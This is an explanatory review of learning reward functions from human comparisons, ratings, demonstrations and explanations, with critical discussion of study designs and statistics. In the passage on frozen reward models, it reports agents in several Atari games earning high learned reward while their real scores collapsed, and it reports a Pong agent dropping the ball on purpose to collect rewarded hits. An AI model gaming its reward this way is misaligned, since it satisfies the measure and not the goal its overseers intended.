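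Three behaviours had no existing reward function. Besides the backflip, the team taught a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run on one leg, using 800 answers, and an agent in Enduro to stay level with other cars, using about 1,300. The researchers gave all the answers themselves and judged success by watching the results. These experiments show that comparisons can convey a new goal, but not that a non-expert could have conveyed it.

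### What people should compare

Christiano and colleagues used simulated answers to test which parts of the method mattered. With 700 answers per robot task, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips. Allowing equal time instead of equal numbers of answers would hardly change this conclusion, because people compare short clips nearly as quickly as single frames.

The team also gave the learner each clip's true total reward as a score, instead of comparisons between clips. A score contains more information, but on the robot tasks the learner did much better with comparisons, because the size of the rewards varied a great deal and made scores hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better. Scores given by people would be harder to learn from, since the researchers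 found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues picked clips at random for people to compare. They did so because they found that Christiano and colleagues' method, which chooses pairs based on disagreement between reward models, slowed training and did no better than random choice.

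### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to address two weaknesses of comparisons. Each comparison conveys at most one bit, so at their assumed rate of 750 answers an hour, a person supplies at most 750 bits an hour. The judge also cannot prefer good behaviour that the agent never happens to produce.

Their system starts with demonstrations by an expert game tester, which the agent learns to imitate. People then compare clips of the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains on the resulting reward model while continuing to learn from the demonstrations. In some experiments, the system also created comparisons by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

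The team tested nine Atari games with 1,133 to 6,800 answers each, mostly from a simulated judge. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before any reward, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q*bert, agents did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 answers than with 6,800 answers alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

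That calculation includes the time spent demonstrating. At normal playing speed, the demonstrations for one game lasted between 12 and 84 minutes, while 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours. A fifth of the demonstrations, often a single play of the game, was enough for a clear improvement. But the saving requires someone who can play well, so it is of little help to a trainer who can only recognise good play.

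Demonstrations can also make an agent perform worse. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, agents did better without them. In Breakout, the expert never used the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce behind it. Automatically marking the expert's clips as better made the agents worse. Comparisons let agents surpass human play in Pong and Enduro, which they could not have done by imitating humans perfectly.

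In 2019 Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which can learn from poor demonstrations. People rank the demonstrations by quality, the system fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to pairs taken from that ranking, and an agent is trained with the reward model. If the model learns what makes some demonstrations better than others, it may give a still higher reward to behaviour better than any of them. Crowdworkers supplied some of the rankings for Atari games by comparing videos, and Brown and colleagues report that the method tolerates a moderate number of wrong rankings.

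Ranking a dozen demonstrations gives 66 pairs, far fewer than the thousands of comparisons in the other Atari experiments. But nobody corrects the reward model once training begins, so the method relies on the trend in the demonstrations continuing beyond the best one. If all the driving demonstrations are too slow, an agent may learn from the ranking that faster is always better.

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when the judgements stop early. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found ways to earn high reward from these models while their game scores collapsed. When judgements continued during training, the team saw this problem only temporarily.

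### How people differed from simulated judges

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, who gave 3,400 or 6,800 answers per game. The instructions again told them to judge only what they could see in the clip. In most games, agents trained on their answers did about as well as agents trained on simulated answers. The table gives the clearest exceptions in the two sets of experiments and the researchers' explanations for them.

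| Task | Study | Result with people's answers | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Christiano and colleagues | Better | The instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright |
| Enduro | Christiano and colleagues | Better | People rewarded any progress towards passing another car |
| Q*bert | Christiano and colleagues | Worse | Short clips of the game are confusing |
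| BeamRider | Ibarz and colleagues | Better | People probably rewarded useful steps towards a high score |
| Pong and Breakout | Ibarz and colleagues | Worse | People cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Ibarz and colleagues | Worse | People punished deaths, which don't reduce the score, and made some mistakes |

People often gave credit for steps towards the goal as well as for the goal itself. In Enduro this was very useful, because an agent that moves at random almost never passes a car and so gets little guidance from the score. In Pong it backfired, because the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to earn an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent learned mainly to avoid dying and hardly moved.

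Ibarz and colleagues had expected people to do best in games that require exploration, because people could encourage an agent to head in promising directions. The contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, but their answers created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues note that MacGlashan and colleagues had already argued that people are bad at this kind of guidance.

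Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were mistakes, which also provides a check on the error rates in simulated experiments. Both studies trained the learner on the assumption that one answer in ten was random. Since a random choice between two options is wrong half the time, this implies an error rate of about 5%, which was slightly low. The simulated judges of Lee and colleagues reversed 10% of answers, at the upper end of the contractors' range.

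When Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes at these rates to simulated answers, performance fell only a little in most games, though it fell a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore can't explain much of the trouble in Pong and Breakout. In those games the contractors consistently rewarded something other than the score, and adding random errors to simulated answers doesn't reproduce that. Whether the contractors were wrong depends partly on how the goal is defined. Someone who thinks a good Pong player keeps the ball in play has a different goal from the game's designer, but probably nobody wanted the agent to miss the ball.

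As in the earlier experiments, each result with human answers comes from one run. The explanation for Pong and Breakout is supported by more than a difference in scores between single runs, because the team also found that the learned rewards diverged from the games' true scores.

### Pairs that look the same

A perfect simulated judge can tell which of two clips is better, however small the difference. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), pairs chosen because several reward models gave conflicting predictions about them often looked identical to real people, so the researchers let people skip questions and chose more pairs at random. With human answers, PEBBLE, the method that Lee and colleagues tested with simulated judges, completely failed to teach a robot arm to close a window, though it made some progress on closing a door.

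*DAPPER* (2025) measured how often people couldn't tell two behaviours apart. The researchers gave people a target, and the correct answer in each pair was the behaviour closer to it. For the most similar pairs, people said they couldn't tell the difference about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the behaviours were different enough.

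These figures suggest that a "can't tell" button is worth having. With one, people shown 100 very similar pairs would answer about 40 and get at most eight of those wrong. If they had to guess on the other 60, they would probably get another 30 wrong, for up to 38 mistakes in 100 answers.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, ask people which comparisons they find easy. In their *distinguishability query*, a person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then says which trajectory in that pair is better, without having to judge the harder pair.

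The first answer also provides evidence about how strong a preference is. Suppose the passenger sees rides A and B as one pair and rides C and D as another, finds A and B easier to tell apart, and prefers A. If ease depends only on the difference in reward, the learner can conclude that

R(A) − R(B) > |R(C) − R(D)|.

An ordinary comparison would reveal only that R(A) is greater than R(B).

Knowing which gap is larger doesn't always settle what the agent should do. For the passenger choosing between the slow route and the one that is frightening one time in ten, the risky route is better only if the gap between slow and frightening is less than nine times the gap between smooth and slow. A distinguishability query on those two pairs can show that the first gap is larger, but not whether it is twice as large or 50 times as large. To find that out, the learner would need more queries, about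 rides of intermediate quality.

According to the general-reader summary of *Comparing Comparisons*, the method learned faster than earlier ones on tasks where robots move or handle objects, and its questions were easier for people to answer. But each query requires watching up to four clips instead of two, so comparing methods at equal numbers of queries would be unfair. How easily people can tell two clips apart may also be a poor measure of how strongly they prefer one, because a better camera angle can make the clips easier to distinguish even if people care little about the difference.

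### Ratings and comparisons in the same time

For *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots before. Seven trained Half-Cheetah to run, seven trained a swimming robot and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips, each one to two seconds long, and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. The two sessions came in random order, with a ten-minute break between them.

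The ratings had only two grades, so they were in effect approval labels. The system sets the boundary between the grades by how many clips each person calls bad, so it doesn't have to guess how strict that person is. If someone calls 30 clips out of 100 bad, the boundary goes between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted rewards. This adjusts for differences in strictness between people, but not for a person who grows stricter during the session.

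On average, people gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so a comparison took 62% longer than a rating. For Half-Cheetah it took more than twice as long, mainly because many pairs looked very similar. In a questionnaire, participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging. They liked the two methods equally, though one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

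On Half-Cheetah, one of the two scored tasks, agents trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with comparisons. On the other task, they did as well or better. With seven people per task, a single bad session has a large effect. One person's ratings for Half-Cheetah produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while the other people's agents usually ended above 20. White and colleagues also show results for the three best participants in each task, among whom ratings did consistently better. But this selection leaves out the people for whom a method failed, which matters a great deal if non-experts are supposed to use it.

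The backflip had no true reward, so the researchers judged the agents by watching videos. Both methods taught the trick, and the researchers thought the best flip learned from ratings was closer to what they had in mind. However, they were comparing only two videos and had designed one of the methods.

The speed advantage may also shrink as training goes on. An approval label carries at most 1 bit, and does so only when both verdicts are equally likely. If nine clips in ten are bad, it carries 0.47 bits, so 14 labels a minute would provide 6.6 bits, compared with up to 8.7 from the comparisons. Even if nobody makes mistakes, labels lose their advantage over well-chosen comparisons once about 85% of clips receive the same verdict. White and colleagues mention this imbalance as a weakness of their method and suggest starting with ratings, then using comparisons for refinement.

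More grades might help. One of the researchers trained agents on Half-Cheetah three times with each number of grades from two to eight, and the agents did better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. The 20 participants may therefore have used one of the less effective versions. But this evidence comes from a single expert, and a newcomer might find it harder to use five or six grades consistently.

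### Judging groups of behaviours

In 2026, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence announced that the group-comparison interface of Kompatscher and colleagues had improved learning from human feedback by 60% (*Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*). The interface shows all the agent's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The person chooses which groups to compare and can remove any clip that doesn't belong. Lines across the chart mark earlier comparisons and suggested new ones.

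Letting people choose the groups could help because some comparisons teach the wrong lesson when the learner sees too many of them. Early in training, a robot learning to walk mostly falls over. If people only tell it that standing is better than lying down, it may learn to stand still. A person who can see the whole range of behaviour can also point out that crawling forwards is better than lying still.

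Kompatscher and colleagues tested the tool with ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work and had at least a year's experience of it. They had to make Hopper move to the right, and their instructions were nearly the same as those Christiano and colleagues had given contractors. After half an hour of training, each person spent 21 minutes giving feedback with the new tool and 21 minutes with ordinary comparisons. The training took longer than either session, so the tool saves time only for people who will use it repeatedly.

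Agents trained with the new tool earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for ordinary comparisons. That is a difference of about 60% between the averages, though the announcement describes it as an improvement of "up to 60%". Results for individual people varied widely, and the new tool produced the better agent for seven of the ten. If the two tools were equally good, one of them would still produce the better agent for at least seven people out of ten about a third of the time. The paper does not claim statistical significance.

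A larger figure in the paper, 69%, comes from experiments with a simulated judge. That difference was statistically significant, but the judge used the hidden rewards to choose which groups to compare, and spread its choices evenly from bad behaviour to good. A person would have to find such groups by exploring the chart.

The participants' error rate was slightly lower with the new tool, at 10.8% compared with 12.8%. Both rates are above the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues found among contractors, even though these participants were experts in reinforcement learning. This suggests that such expertise gives little protection against mistakes, but because the tasks were different, it doesn't show that experience makes people worse judges.

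Nine of the ten participants called the tool efficient. The tenth preferred ordinary comparisons because there were only three options to choose from. On average, participants rated the tool as harder to use, and one who could make more comparisons with it also found it more mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for concentrated, well-trained users and for fewer than 200 behaviours at a time. They also warn that someone who judges whole groups carelessly can add many wrong answers at once.

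## Experiments in which people also explained their choices

Only a few experiments have asked people to explain their choices, and they are small. The largest that used a separate group for each method had 36 participants, with 12 in each group.

### Naming the feature behind a choice

Basu and colleagues tested their feature question on driving style. Ten students, each with at least a year's driving experience, watched pairs of simulated drives. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a second question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. The system then fitted one reward function to each set of answers, interpreting the second set with Basu and colleagues' formula for how people name features.

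The students were expressing their own preferences, so nobody could score the two reward functions against a true one. Instead, the researchers created ten new traffic situations. In each, the student saw the best drive according to each reward function and chose between them. The students chose the drive from the reward function learned with feature answers 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on whether it was what they wanted, whether they would like to ride in the car, and whether it combined safety and efficiency in the right way.

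The people who gave the answers also judged the result, which is a strength of this test. But the 100 choices came from only ten pairs of reward functions, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent choices would be. If one student's plain comparisons happened to produce a bad driver, the student would reject that driver in most of their ten choices.

The number of queries was also the same with and without explanations, but a student who named a feature each time gave 40 answers instead of 20. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 20 explained comparisons are better than the 30 or so plain ones a student might have made in the same time. The students didn't seem to mind the extra question. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that it was useful was 5.8, and they agreed that they would answer it even if it meant extra work.

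Students could also skip the feature question. In simulations, this option had improved the learned weights as long as the learner didn't try to predict when people would use it. A pilot study suggested that people skip when no feature stands out. With seven features, that meant each had between an 8% and a 21% chance of being named, compared with 14% if people guessed at random. The system lost little information when a student skipped, because it still used the student's choice between the two drives.

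### Whether giving a reason improves the choice itself

In a pilot with a few people, the researchers were surprised to find that participants chose the better drive more reliably when they also answered a feature question. The rationality coefficient β, fitted separately for the two kinds of query, was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. If two drives differ in reward by 0.5, people would pick the better one 69% of the time at β = 1.6 and 94% of the time at β = 5.65. Participants also gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that answering feature questions made them better at comparing the drives.

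This would be an important benefit if it were real, because giving a reason would improve the comparison as well as add information. But Basu and colleagues point out that the two kinds of query used different pairs of drives. To make the feature answers useful, the system picked drives that differed in only a few features, and those may be easier to compare. The fitted coefficient accounts for the size of the reward gap, but not for how many features differ. Two drives that differ only in speed are easy to compare, but if one is faster, follows the car in front more closely and drifts out of its lane, a person has to weigh three differences, even if the total reward gap is the same.

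To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show people the same pairs with and without the feature question. A study by Merker and colleagues comes fairly close. Their method chooses pairs that differ on a neglected feature and tells people to concentrate on that feature. Twelve people answered questions about a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee, with and without each part of the method. After ten queries per task, the chosen pairs and the instruction had each significantly increased the reward the robot achieved, and together they increased it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

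Choosing better pairs therefore helps by itself, which supports Basu and colleagues' caution about their pilot. The instruction also helped, and people found the questions easier with it. However, some of the improvement may come from the robot assuming that people followed the instruction, rather than from more careful answers. The robot also gave the explanation, and being told what to look at is different from having to say what one looked at. Two participants disliked the narrow focus. One was unsure how much weight to give the named feature, and the other preferred to decide how to balance the features.

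### Making many comparisons out of one explanation

Peng and colleagues ask for more than one feature and also draw conclusions from what the person leaves out. Their main task borrows the mushroom-picking setting of Sumers and colleagues, with mushrooms that vary in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The full method works as follows:

1. The person says which of two mushrooms is better.
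2. The person compares the same mushrooms one feature at a time, for example by saying which has the better colour.
3. The person describes in words which features mattered for the overall choice.
4. The system treats every feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It creates new pairs by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms, and keeps the same winner.
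5. The system fits a reward for each feature and adds these up to get the reward for a mushroom. In the fit, the comparisons of whole mushrooms count as much as the comparisons of single features.

If someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy brown one and mentions only colour, the system adds a second pair in which a heavy green mushroom is preferred to a light brown one. If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions two, the system can swap one or more of the other four in 15 ways. The 15 new pairs are far less useful than 15 new answers, though, because they all depend on the same assumption about the four unmentioned features.

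Peng and colleagues chose the more cautious of two versions of this step. Their system swaps only the values that appear in the pair, so it doesn't generalize from a light mushroom and a heavy one to medium-weight ones. The other version would treat weight as irrelevant in general.

With simulated answers, the single-feature comparisons and the swapped pairs each helped the learner, and using both worked best. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. The team then tried descriptions that people had written for an earlier study about booking flights. Some were untidy or odd, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The language model GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method still needed fewer comparisons than learning from comparisons alone.

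For the user study, the team split 36 crowdworkers into three groups of 12. The first group compared only mushrooms, the second also compared their features, and the third did both and wrote descriptions. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. The learner again did best with the full method, particularly when few features mattered.

The researchers taught the crowdworkers to read a reward function and calculate how tasty each mushroom was, then asked them to answer according to the function on the screen rather than their own tastes. This let the researchers score the learned rewards against the true ones, which Basu and colleagues could not do. But someone who sees that only colour has a value can copy the reason straight from the screen. The study shows that people can pass on a reason they have been given, but not that they know the reasons for their own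 preferences.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equal effort

Peng and colleagues conclude that their full method does not significantly increase effort. People who used it did not report significantly more difficulty describing their preferences, or significantly more frustration, than people who only chose between mushrooms, and they did not take significantly longer. The middle group did worse on all three measures.

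This pattern is strange, because the third group did everything the middle group did and then also wrote a description. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature, but the third group did both. The groups may also have differed by chance, since people vary a great deal in how fast they work and how easily they get frustrated, and 12 people are too few to average this out.

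A made-up example shows how much such a study can miss. Suppose plain comparisons take ten minutes on average, individual times have a standard deviation of four minutes, and adding explanations really takes two more minutes. With 12 people per group and the usual 5% threshold, the study would fail to detect this 20% increase about two times in three. Even if both groups had the same average time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3.4 minutes either side of zero, so comparisons with explanations could still take a third longer.

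The three-group study did not show that effort is about equal, because it did not decide in advance how large a difference matters and then collect enough data to rule out a difference of that size. Its reported statistics also appear to have the form used when the same 12 people try both methods, but each person tried only one, so the exact probabilities are doubtful.

Merker and colleagues compared the workload their participants reported with that of 12 people in an earlier study, who had taught the robot by physically guiding its arm. Average workload was 17.4 for answering questions and 24.2 for guiding the arm. That is 28% lower for answering questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not show that the two methods are equally tiring. Physical demand alone averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm, a clear difference even with groups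 of 12.

### Saying how the behaviour should change

People can also say what they would change instead of making a comparison. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person watches one robot trajectory and types a remark such as "move farther from the stove". People also comment this way on language models' answers, but a robot first has to learn how the words relate to its movements.

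The system learns this from pairs of trajectories with a sentence that describes how they differ. It represents trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, arranged so that adding the sentence's list to the first trajectory's list leads towards the second. Suppose the first number stands for distance from the stove and the second for speed. A trajectory that passes near the stove might be (−0.5, 0.2), and "move farther from the stove" might be (1, 0). Adding them gives an imaginary trajectory of (0.5, 0.2). The system then draws two kinds of conclusion:

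- The person prefers the imaginary trajectory to the one they watched. If the reward is a weighted sum, distance from the stove has a positive weight.
- The person prefers it to the results of other remarks they could have made. "Move faster" would have led to (−0.5, 1.2), so distance has a larger weight than speed.

Each conclusion becomes a Bradley–Terry comparison. In simulations, using both kinds worked better than either alone. The second kind is riskier, because people tend to remark on whatever is most wrong at the moment. Someone who cares more about speed than the stove may still mention the stove if the robot is moving at the right speed but is about to hit a pan.

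*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the work more fully and adds an experiment. Ten people used a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on a stove. Each person gave 20 remarks and compared 20 pairs; half started with the remarks and half with the comparisons. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory that the learned reward function ranked highest.

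These ratings were significantly better overall with remarks than with comparisons. In a survey, the average score across questions was 23.9% higher for remarks. Nine of the ten people found remarks time-efficient, while only one said this of comparisons. However, more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than remarks (six). People took 11.3% less time per query with remarks. They watched only half as many trajectories but had to type, which must have used up much of the time saved. Hirota and colleagues expect speaking would be faster than typing.

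Several details of the study favoured remarks. The same ten people had already taken part in an experiment in which they corrected the robot with remarks, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the results. The system chose the pairs for comparison at random, so some were nearly identical and took a long time to judge. People did not try comparisons chosen for information gain. Before anyone could use the system, it also needed 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success in picking up the spoon. It can only use remarks about things that appeared in this material.

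The ratings were noisy. When people gave remarks, the average rating fell between the fifth query and the tenth, even though the learner had twice as much information by then. Hirota and colleagues suggest that this was chance, or that people were more lenient early on, when they had seen only five trajectories. In a separate test, ten people gave remarks on trajectories chosen either for information gain or at random. Those chosen for information gain led to slightly better ratings, but the difference was not significant. Each person saw 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so the two methods must often have shown the same ones.

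*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) keeps the comparison and makes the written reason optional. A language model matches the reason to the designers' list of features and infers whether the person approved and whether the feature was high or low. The system then finds the part of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and raises or lowers the reward there. People can therefore choose a clip and still criticise part of it. In one example, a person prefers clip B but complains that the robot went too close to a group of people. An ordinary comparison would reinforce the close pass along with everything else in the clip.

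### Asking for more or less of a quality

Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, reduce the remark to a quality and a direction. Someone with a household robot could ask it to walk more softly or take smaller steps at night. First, the developers rank example clips by each quality, such as softness or step size, and the system learns a scoring function for each. This is the same learning-to-rank problem as ordering search results. The system then learns a reward function that accepts a target score for each quality.

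To find the right targets, the agent first shows behaviour from the middle of the range. If the user asks for smaller steps, it discards the upper half of the range and shows the middle of what remains. Four requests narrow the range of possible step sizes to a sixteenth of the original.

A program generated the requests in the experiments from simple measurements, such as judging softness by how fast the feet landed. No users took part, although according to the abstract, users can get the behaviour they want after giving feedback about ten times. The table compares the method with an improved version of learning from comparisons. For each task, the program tried to reach 20 target behaviours, and a search failed if it took more than 500 answers. The averages include only successful searches.

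| Task | Success with requests | Average requests | Success with comparisons | Average comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes in a car | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting with a robot arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | Not reported |
| Walking on two legs | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

A second version of the method, which makes one small change at a time, needed between 4 and 12 requests. Both versions had more trouble with extreme targets, such as very soft walking.

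These figures leave out the developers' work. The first version needed about 200 clips, ranked by two qualities. If a person ranked them by comparing two at a time, each ranking would take at least 1,245 comparisons, because an ordering of 200 items contains about that many bits and each comparison gives at most one. The two rankings together would take about 2,490. For the walking robot, each user saves about 81 answers, so it would take roughly 30 users to save as many answers as the developers' comparisons. A popular product would have far more users than that, but a single household teaching its own robot something new would not.

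The comparison is also uneven because the targets included only qualities already on the system's feature list. A user who disliked how the robot swung its arms could have shown this by choosing between clips, but not by making requests about softness and step size. Any system with a fixed list of features has this weakness.

Ordinary people can at least help teach the qualities. *AlignDiff* (2023) asked crowdworkers to compare two videos on each quality separately instead of choosing an overall winner. Some qualities, such as how human a movement looks, have no obvious measurement. Even for speed, which is easy to measure, human labels led to more distinct behaviours.

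### Testing whether the reasons themselves help

A comparison in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a learner may do better with reasons without using what they mean. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues collected 350 human comparisons of paths taken by a simulated off-road robot. For each, the person also ticked one or more reasons for the choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

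The reward model was a neural network with two outputs, the reward and a prediction of which reasons the person had ticked. Both outputs used the same internal representation of the path, so learning to predict the reasons could also improve the reward. This connection is looser than in ReCouPLe, which makes the stated reason account for the choice.

The team also tested a change that doesn't require people to explain their choices. It penalises the reward model for giving very large rewards and for changing the reward abruptly from one moment to the next. Comparisons of whole paths provide little information about the reward at each step, and this smoothing makes up for that.

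The robot learned from a standard task reward plus the learned human reward, weighted at either 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows how often it reached the goal without a collision. It also shows how often three annotators preferred its paths in side-by-side tests, without knowing which method had produced each path.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
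|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and smoothing | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

In the first two rows, adding reasons at the lower weight raised success by nearly seven percentage points and almost doubled the annotators' approval. But smoothing without reasons did slightly better on both measures at that weight, and much better at the higher one. Adding reasons to smoothing raised success at the lower weight and reduced it at the higher one, while the annotators' preferences hardly changed. The only consistent benefit of reasons was that robots kept further from obstacles on average.

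Many of these differences are small. The increase from 66.7% to 73.3% is two more successes in 30 test drives, so the gap between reasons and smoothing at the lower weight means little. The baseline was also weak. Plain comparisons had not improved the robot's success rate, which was 67.5% when it was trained on the task reward alone. Almost any sensible restriction may help a reward model that is this poorly constrained.

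Nayak and colleagues' result raises a question about the studies that had no such control. PREDILECT also uses reasons to add training terms that restrict the reward model, so a fair test would include other restrictions that use no reasons. The swapped pairs in the mushroom study push the learner towards rewards that depend on few features, and they helped most when only one feature mattered. A learner that penalised the use of many features might have gained some of the same advantage from plain comparisons. This concern applies less to Basu and colleagues' study, where the learner only had to estimate seven weights. The main uncertainty there is whether the reasons or the easier pairs produced the improvement.

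The control doesn't show that reasons are useless. Smoothing cannot reveal whether someone chose a large red box for its size or its colour, but Nayak and colleagues did not set out to test that kind of problem. A more direct test would be to shuffle the reasons at random among the comparisons and retrain the reward model. If the model did just as well with the wrong reasons, the benefit could not have come from what the reasons meant.

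## Studies of how people make these judgements

A learner can make good use of every answer and still go wrong if it misinterprets people's answers. Most of the systems described so far assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent earns more reward, but people may be judging something else. When they explain a choice, they may also be wrong about why they made it.

### What it means to prefer a clip

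Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two models of these choices. In the *total-reward* model, people add up the reward in each clip and usually pick the higher total. This is the Bradley–Terry model in its usual form. In the *regret* model, people judge how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done, counting what it can still earn after the clip ends. One of the simulated judges in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used nearly the same measure, with an expert as the standard. The clip with less regret is more likely to win:

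P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(B) − regret(A)])).

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the trip. It starts six moves away, so its highest possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. In clip A, the van drives three squares away from the destination and picks up the only coin on the map. In clip B, it drives three squares towards the destination.

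| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Best possible total for the whole trip, given these moves | 39 | 44 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

Under the total-reward model, people pick A 73% of the time. Under the regret model, they pick B 99% of the time.

If people do pick B, a learner that uses the total-reward model will infer, strangely, that people dislike coins. Both clips contain three moves and neither reaches the destination, so the coin is the only difference that can explain the choice.

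The two models also treat luck differently. When outcomes are uncertain, Knox and colleagues measure regret by comparing each action with the action that is best on average, regardless of the actual outcome. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket gets a high total reward but still has some regret under this measure, because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to find the best behaviour, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Clips that contain only the best actions have zero regret, so the judge prefers them to all others, which shows the agent what to do. Comparisons based on total reward aren't always enough, partly because comparing equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. Such a constant could turn the penalty for each move into a reward, and the agent would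 then avoid its destination forever.

To see which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The scoring was much like the example above, with a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers expressed the points as dollars and let people practise driving the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

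They scored each model with the same penalty that learners use to fit rewards. The average penalty was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. Regret describes the answers better than total reward does, but it still predicts any single answer poorly. More direct evidence for regret comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, where people tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's position. The total-reward model can't explain this preference.

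With between about 18 and 91 answers, the regret model produced a near-perfect agent more often than the total-reward model did, while with 181 or more, both models always produced one. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the total-reward model, and without those pairs it produced agents that did worse than one moving at random.

The regret model has drawbacks too. It assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which a non-expert watching a humanoid robot may not. The learner also has to work out the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers, which takes so much computing that Knox and colleagues used an approximation. The participants in their study were working towards a given goal and knew the exact scoring rules, and people may judge differently when the goals are their own.

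### Getting people to answer as the learner expects

Instead of fitting the model to people, a designer can try to fit people's answers to the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

- They showed people each clip's total reward or regret next to the video. This requires knowing the reward function already, so it only tests whether people can be steered at all.
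- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with practice and feedback. In a follow-up, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game with different scoring.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage total reward they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

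The table shows how often people's answers matched the model the researchers were steering them towards, compared with an unsteered control group.

| Change | Target model | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
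| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, people's answers matched regret more often than total reward. That left less room to steer them towards regret, and neither the new question nor training in another game did so. The researchers also tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% when the question asked about decision-making, but the difference was not statistically significant.

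These figures come from small groups. The experiment that showed people the numbers had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The significance tests treat the 400 to 500 answers from each of these smaller groups as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

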